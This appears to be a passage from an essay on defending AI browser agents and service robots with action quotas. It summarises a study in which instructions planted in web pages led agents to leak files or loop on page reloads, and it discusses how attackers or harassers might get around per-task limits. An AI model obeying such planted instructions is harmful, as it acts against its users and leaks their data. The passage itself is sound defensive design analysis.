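Security researchers have found the same problem in AI agents that operate a web browser. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in web pages that got agents to do things their users had not asked for, such as leaking files or reloading a page endlessly. The attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts. Among other defenses, the paper proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a given time or on a given task.

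They warn that strict limits can interfere with legitimate work, especially exploratory or multi-step tasks. Blocking repeated actions can also stop an agent from retrying something that failed, while an attacker may get around the block by varying the action slightly. These objections are based on reasoning, because the experiments tested the attacks and did not measure how often a limit would disrupt ordinary users.

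Shapira and colleagues suggest that the agent estimate from the user's original instruction how much work the task should take, and receive a matching quota of actions. An agent asked to summarize a web page, for instance, would exceed its quota if it started posting comments.

Quotas for robot tasks are easier to set, because most tasks have a natural number of visits. A meal delivery needs one approach, and perhaps a second if nobody answers and the resident agrees to it. A care plan states the number of visits a day and when the plan ends. An evacuation warning needs as many knocks as it takes to get an answer, at each home in the affected area, until the emergency is over. A quota for each task could catch a faulty robot that knocks six times to deliver one meal, even at a door that is still under its daily cap.

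The operator should set these quotas for each type of task rather than let a language model estimate them from the order. Otherwise a harasser could ask a robot to deliver 40 leaflets one at a time, and the model might reasonably estimate that the task needs 40 visits.

Each task's quota must also stay within the door's limit. Otherwise, the man with the knocking robot could place eight separate orders for one visit each.
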